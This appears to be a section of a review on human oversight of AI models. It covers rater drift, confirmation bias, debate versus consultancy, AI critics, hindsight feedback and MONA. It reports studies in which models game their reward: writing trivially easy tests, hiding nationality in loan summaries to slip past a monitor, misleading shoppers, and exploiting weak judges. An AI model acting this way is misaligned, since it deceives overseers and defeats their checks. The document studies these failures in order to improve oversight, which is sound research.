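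The developer can notice a change more cheaply by having raters judge some items again weeks later, without telling them the items are repeats. The developer needs to check which way verdicts changed, because chance reversals and a real shift can produce the same share of matching verdicts. Suppose raters judge 100 wrong answers twice and give the same verdict on 68. If 16 of the other 32 verdicts changed from rejection to approval and 16 changed the other way, the false approval rate stayed the same. If 24 changed to approval and only 8 to rejection, the rate rose by 16 percentage points, which would rarely happen by chance.

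Showing raters the same items again to measure how their judgments have changed can cause some of that change. Seeing a claim a second time made moderators slightly more likely to believe it, so raters might approve a repeated wrong answer because it is familiar. Developers can check for this by showing the same items to similar raters who have never seen them.

A developer can calculate a false approval rate for each month by mixing in known-answer items, for which it already has a reliable answer, with the normal work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends similar calibration tasks, along with periodic audits, for labels that change over time. But the known-answer items have to be as difficult as the rest of the work. Schroeder and colleagues included quotations on which nearly everyone in a pilot had agreed, and annotators failed these checks about equally often with and without AI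 suggestions. The checks showed that annotators still understood the task, but not how strongly the suggestions had changed their other verdicts.

The emissions experiment also shows why the difficulty of known-answer items matters. Annotators caught 82% of wrong figures that contained a typing error or an invented number, but only 31% of those that broke a definition in the annotators' instructions. A developer who used only typing errors as known-answer items would greatly overestimate how well annotators caught other mistakes. The developer also has to replace known-answer items as raters learn to recognize them, but keep enough old ones to compare results across months.

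## Do the protective procedures work with real judges?

People can use extra help to reassure themselves that a model is right instead of looking for its mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave participants internet access and about 20 minutes per question, and gave one group a list of things to check. The list did not make participants more accurate. Doing research also left participants more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

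### Research that reassured people

The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the UK through Upwork. Over several weeks, each answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Experts wrote the questions or helped reword them so that nobody could find an answer by pasting a question into a search engine.

Participants first recorded how likely they thought each option was. They then read an answer from GPT-4, which was right on 36 of the 48 questions. They knew only that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time." About half also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, such as what exactly the Lojban word "klaku" means. Everyone then searched online, without AI, and gave a final probability.

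People with the guidance got 73% of the questions right and people without it got 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. Someone who accepted all of GPT-4's answers without reading them would have scored 75%.

People grew more confident in GPT-4's answer when they read it, and more confident again after their research. This happened with both right and wrong answers, though the rise was smaller for wrong ones. The guidance made people more cautious about GPT-4's answers only when those answers were right, which is the opposite of what it was meant to do.

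One possible reason, based on participants' notes, is that many of them took a failure to find a contradiction as support for the answer. One, whose confidence in a wrong answer had grown, reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI." On a hard question, failing to find a contradiction is weak evidence. For example, if 20 minutes of searching turns up a contradiction for 20% of wrong answers and for no right ones, finding none should raise the probability that an answer is right only from 75% to about 79%.

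Better guidance might have helped. When experts looked at the research questions for the 12 wrong answers, they thought only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

An extended version, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), reports that the first 67 participants did significantly worse with the guidance than without it (72% against 74%). For the other 39, the researchers added a $15 bonus for each right answer and explicitly allowed longer searches. The disadvantage disappeared, but with so few people that could be chance.

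They also recruited ten people who never saw an AI answer. This group's scores also averaged 73% but varied much more. Two people scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had read GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to establish a pattern, but GPT-4's answers may have helped the weakest researchers and hurt the strongest, whom a developer would most want as overseers.

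Everyone in the main experiment recorded a view before reading GPT-4's answer, which is one proposed remedy for anchoring. They still became more confident in wrong answers. Recording a view first may have made the increase smaller, but the experiment can't show whether it did, because it had no comparison group that skipped this step.

### Answering what they know and deferring on the rest

Before the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues tried a very simple form of debate. They had 192 people from Prolific chat with GPT-3.5 about four questions each, on the same subjects. When asked directly, the model answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Half the participants first read arguments the model had written for both options.

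People who only chatted got 69% right, significantly less than the model's 75%. Those who had also read both arguments got 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score. The researchers could not show that the arguments improved people's accuracy overall.

The arguments did seem to help in the cases that matter most for oversight. When the model's initial answer was wrong, people who had read both sides were more accurate than people who had not. Their confidence in the model's answer also rose less, on average by the equivalent of going from 50% to 74%, compared with 50% to 83% for people who only chatted. The accuracy result came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

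Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although the model had initially been wrong. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer during the chat. In 40, the person drew out contradictory statements, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. These people questioned the model skillfully, but their approach depends on the model contradicting itself. A model that was consistently wrong, or that deceived people competently, would give them far fewer contradictions to find.

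The results were disappointing partly because an earlier experiment had looked promising. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues found that people who conversed with a model did better on difficult questions than either the model or people working alone. They suggested that strategies such as cross-examining the model had contributed. Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and found that, on a test of factual knowledge, longer conversations were associated with worse results. People sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

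People probably answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model is right 75% of the time on any question. Together they would get 82.5%, which is 7.5 points better than the model alone, even though the person never spotted a flaw in an argument. If the model improves to 98%, the pair gets 98.6%, and the person adds only 0.6 points.

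The reanalysis can't prove this, because people may have had longer conversations about harder questions. It also doesn't explain why conversation length made no significant difference in Bowman and colleagues' other task, where people answered questions about long stories they didn't have time to finish.

### An easy baseline and a harder one

Debates with several rounds have a better record than one-turn debates. In the first experiments, people debated stories in one or two turns, and judges' accuracy did not improve significantly. In 2023 Michael and colleagues gave debaters a text that the judge could not see, and judges were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy, in which one expert argues for one answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) note in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that this worked with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4.

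In 2024 Khan and colleagues found that debate had an advantage when the debaters were AI models. Judges became more accurate when the researchers selected debaters for persuasiveness. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often whether or not they were right.

In both studies, the researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who trusted it completely would be right only 50% of the time. A procedure can beat this baseline just by making judges less trusting. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of baseline matters.

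In one study, 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. In some sessions two copies of GPT-4o debated a claim, and in others one copy argued for an assigned verdict. The AI cited sources, and the judge could ask questions over three rounds.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
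| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups by about the same amount. It beat consultancy by 10 percentage points overall, but the gap of 4.7 points among sceptics could be due to chance. Consultants did harm mainly by talking judges out of correct views. Judges who began with the right verdict gave it up in about half of the sessions where the consultant argued against it.

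Judges reached the right verdict in about 84% of the sessions where the consultant was right and 37% of those where it was wrong. The consultant was right about half the time, so the judges' overall accuracy was 60%. If it had been right 75% of the time and the judges had reacted the same way, they would have scored about 72%, slightly better than after debate. Debate's 10-point advantage therefore depends on how often the researchers made the consultant argue for something false.

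In real use, a model normally picks its own answer. Open consultancy reproduces this by letting the consultant argue for the answer it selects as correct, which makes trusting the consultant a much better strategy. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which an oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant. In 2024, Kenton and other researchers used weak AI models as judges and found no consistent overall advantage for debate over open consultancy, although debate did help when the overseen model was wrong.

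Roger, who proposed the term in 2024, described a version that is an even harder baseline. The developer trains the consultant on the judge's confidence that its answer is right, so the consultant learns to be convincing. This is closer to RLHF, and Recchia and colleagues did not test it.

The experiments also used old models. Newer ones would presumably get more of the questions right, so a procedure would have to work better to beat simply trusting the model's answers.

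Beating open consultancy on accuracy shouldn't be the only goal, because two equally accurate judges can differ in how useful their verdicts are for training. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 75 are right. A judge who accepts them all gives 75 correct verdicts. So does a judge who rejects ten of the wrong answers and, by mistake, ten of the right ones. The first judge has a false approval rate of 100% and gives every answer the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the verdicts. The second accepts 87% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, so training on those verdicts would favor right answers.

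Experimenters have good reason to make consultants argue for false answers. If a model is wrong only occasionally, an experiment needs a great many questions to show whether judges notice. A model that deceived people selectively could also be right nearly all the time, so trusting it would seem sensible until it deceived them about something important.

### Debate with judges who start out wrong

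Most of Rahman and colleagues' judges had the right verdict before the debate started. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, choosing participants so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Its five experiments had 507 participants in total and covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the debates, giving each side three turns of up to 100 words, and each participant judged only one case.

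Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy, again with the consultant assigned to the wrong side half of the time, left accuracy roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The debate group happened to start lower and had more room to improve, so the final gap of about nine points is probably a fairer measure of debate's advantage than the 16-point gain. A score of 57.6% is also not much better than guessing between two answers, so a developer could not rely on a single verdict.

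A debate that corrected a judge's general belief should also help with related questions. Carro and colleagues tested this in another experiment by asking judges, after the debate, about a different claim on the same topic. Judges got 58.4% right, almost the same as when the question matched the debate, but not significantly better than chance.

Combining several judges' verdicts worked better. When the researchers pooled individual verdicts in a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Judges who discussed the debate with each other did not become more accurate, scoring 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Voting may do better because people who vote separately don't pass their mistakes on to each other, but the two results come from different sets of verdicts and differ only slightly.

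Judges' confidence also helped indicate which verdicts were right. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of the verdicts given after the debate were right. This rose to 75% among verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, but these made up only 28% of the total. A developer could act on the confident verdicts and send the other cases to experts, at considerable cost.

Neither Carro and colleagues nor Rahman and colleagues trained their debaters to win. Such training could teach debaters rhetorical tricks like those Liu and colleagues tested, which shifted verdicts in debates about detective stories towards whichever side used them.

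This result may overstate the danger to a real debate. To add a trick, Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches and left the opponent's as they were, so the opponent never had a chance to point it out. They also kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none of them the other way, which probably removed many tricks that would have failed. But the result could also understate the danger, because they wrote their tricks to a plan, and a model that learned from thousands of verdicts might find tricks that work better on people.

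### Evidence without a verdict

AI critics have also had mixed results with human judges. McAleese and colleagues (2024) found that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people who worked with it did no better than it did alone. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) cite this result in *Human-AI Complementarity* and ask whether the kind of help matters.

The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, had people recruited through Prolific check 1,918 sentences from a Gemini model's answers for factual errors. An AI fact-checker that searched the web was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people without help and 80.6% for a majority vote of the people who checked each sentence.

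People were still more accurate than the AI on the sentences where it was least confident. The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the level of agreement among the runs as its confidence. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people's majority verdict was right 71.3%. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

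Jain and colleagues then tried ten kinds of AI help with the low-confidence sentences. People relied on the AI too much when they saw its verdict, explanation or level of confidence. They did best when they saw only the search results and the quotations the AI had selected. This evidence helped them when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, which would mean that people were right on roughly 85% of the sentences left to them.

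This is one of the few results in which people and an AI together clearly beat the AI alone. It may also explain why Recchia and colleagues' participants struggled, since they all read the model's conclusion before searching. The hotel rater described earlier might do better with a few relevant lines from the log than with a critic's opinion of the booking report.

The result is limited because the fact-checker was a separate system with no incentive to mislead anyone. A model defending its own answer might quote selectively, as in the Belphins example. People also judged only about 15% of the sentences, chosen by a method that assumes the AI is unsure when it is likely to be wrong. If the AI were consistently and confidently wrong about some sentences, the method would not select them for people to judge.

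As raters became better at the task, the evidence also stopped helping them, and assistance that included the AI's opinion made them less accurate. Most experiments with human judges last a single session, so they would miss this change. A developer would have to keep testing whether a form of assistance still helped its users.

### Tests of methods that change the reward

Developers need more than better verdicts, because a model might still learn to influence the judge. Tests of hindsight feedback and step-wise approval examined how models behave after training, but they relied almost entirely on simulated judges and automatic rules.

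Liang and colleagues trained one shopping assistant on ratings given right after the conversation and another on ratings given after a simulated purchase. In both cases, a language model played the customer and gave the ratings. The researchers then had 200 people from Prolific shop with one assistant or the other, 20 people for each of ten scenarios.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
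|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning whether the product was suitable | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

A purchase scored −1 if the product lacked the feature the person needed, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable one. The assistant trained on immediate ratings therefore left people slightly worse off, on average, than if they had bought nothing.

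Right after the conversation, people were about equally happy with both assistants, so a developer who collected ratings only then would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. Their satisfaction with the two assistants differed once they learned whether they had bought the right thing.

This is good evidence that a model trained on simulated hindsight can treat real people better. It doesn't show that people give useful hindsight ratings during training, because the training used no human ratings. Shopping also suits the method unusually well. The simulation could look up whether a television had 8K resolution, but predicting the consequences of medical advice or a large change to a company's software would be much harder.

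Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA, their version of step-wise approval, without human judges. In one test, a Gemini model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that were correct but far too easy. The model earned a high measured reward, but its programs did badly on better tests it had never seen. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. The researchers repeated the training ten times with each method.

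In another test, a model summarized loan applications and then approved or rejected them from the summaries alone. An automated monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers had built the data so that cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time and nationality indicated it every time. Over five runs, ordinary training produced a model that passed information about nationality through its summaries without triggering the monitor. Changing only the nationality on an application changed this model's decisions but not those of the model trained with MONA, which scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

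The monitor's penalty apparently did not teach the model to conceal nationality. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still left it out of the text. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training. In the Gemini run that Google described, by contrast, the penalty does seem to have caused the omission.

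These tests support the claim that MONA removes the reward for cheating over several steps. They don't show whether people can recognize a harmful step when a model presents it as useful, because an AI rater or a fixed rule gave the approval each time. The researchers also told the programming model to start as a bad programmer, so that training could improve it, and they say this may have affected what it learned.

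Kenton and colleagues have now tested debate in training too, with an AI judge. They trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems and used a weaker model to judge its solutions. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic arguing against each solution, accuracy held up for much longer and peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model trained with the answer key. The stability matters more than the small gain at the peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. The benefit also depended on restricting the critic, which otherwise learned to win almost every debate.

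A model's writing can also sway automated monitors, so replacing people with them does not by itself remove the problem. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that stronger AI judges are less biased than weaker ones but still biased.

### The best test of each procedure

The table lists the most informative test of each procedure. Researchers trained a model with the procedure only in the tests of hindsight feedback, step-wise approval and debate during training.

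| Procedure | Failure it addresses | Best test | Kind of judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research guidance written by the model | People can't tell what to check | Recchia and colleagues, main experiment | 106 freelancers | 73% right with guidance, 74% without |
| Recording a verdict first | Anchoring on the model's answer | Recchia and colleagues, main experiment | The same freelancers, with no comparison group | Confidence in wrong answers still rose |
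| Reading arguments for both answers | Hearing only one side | Recchia and colleagues, preliminary experiment | 192 online participants | 73% right with both arguments, 69% without, 75% for the model alone; seemed to help when the model was wrong |
| Debate over several rounds | A persuasive argument for a wrong answer | Carro and colleagues | Online participants, about half with a false belief | 41.3% right before, 57.6% after |
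| Voting after a debate | One judge's mistakes | Carro and colleagues | Small groups of participants | 45.8% right before, 65.3% after |
| Showing evidence without the AI's verdict | Relying too much on the AI | Jain and colleagues | Online raters, on sentences where the AI was unsure | 91.3% right overall, 87.7% for the AI alone; the benefit faded with practice |
| Hindsight feedback | Approval before the consequences are known | Liang and colleagues | Simulated in training, 200 people in the final test | Regret fell from 64% to 23% |
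| Step-wise approval | Cheating over several steps | Farquhar and colleagues | AI raters and fixed rules | Prevented the multi-step cheating; no test with people |
| Debate during training | Learning to exploit the judge | Kenton and colleagues | A weaker AI model | Peak accuracy of 74.7%, against 72.6% without a critic |
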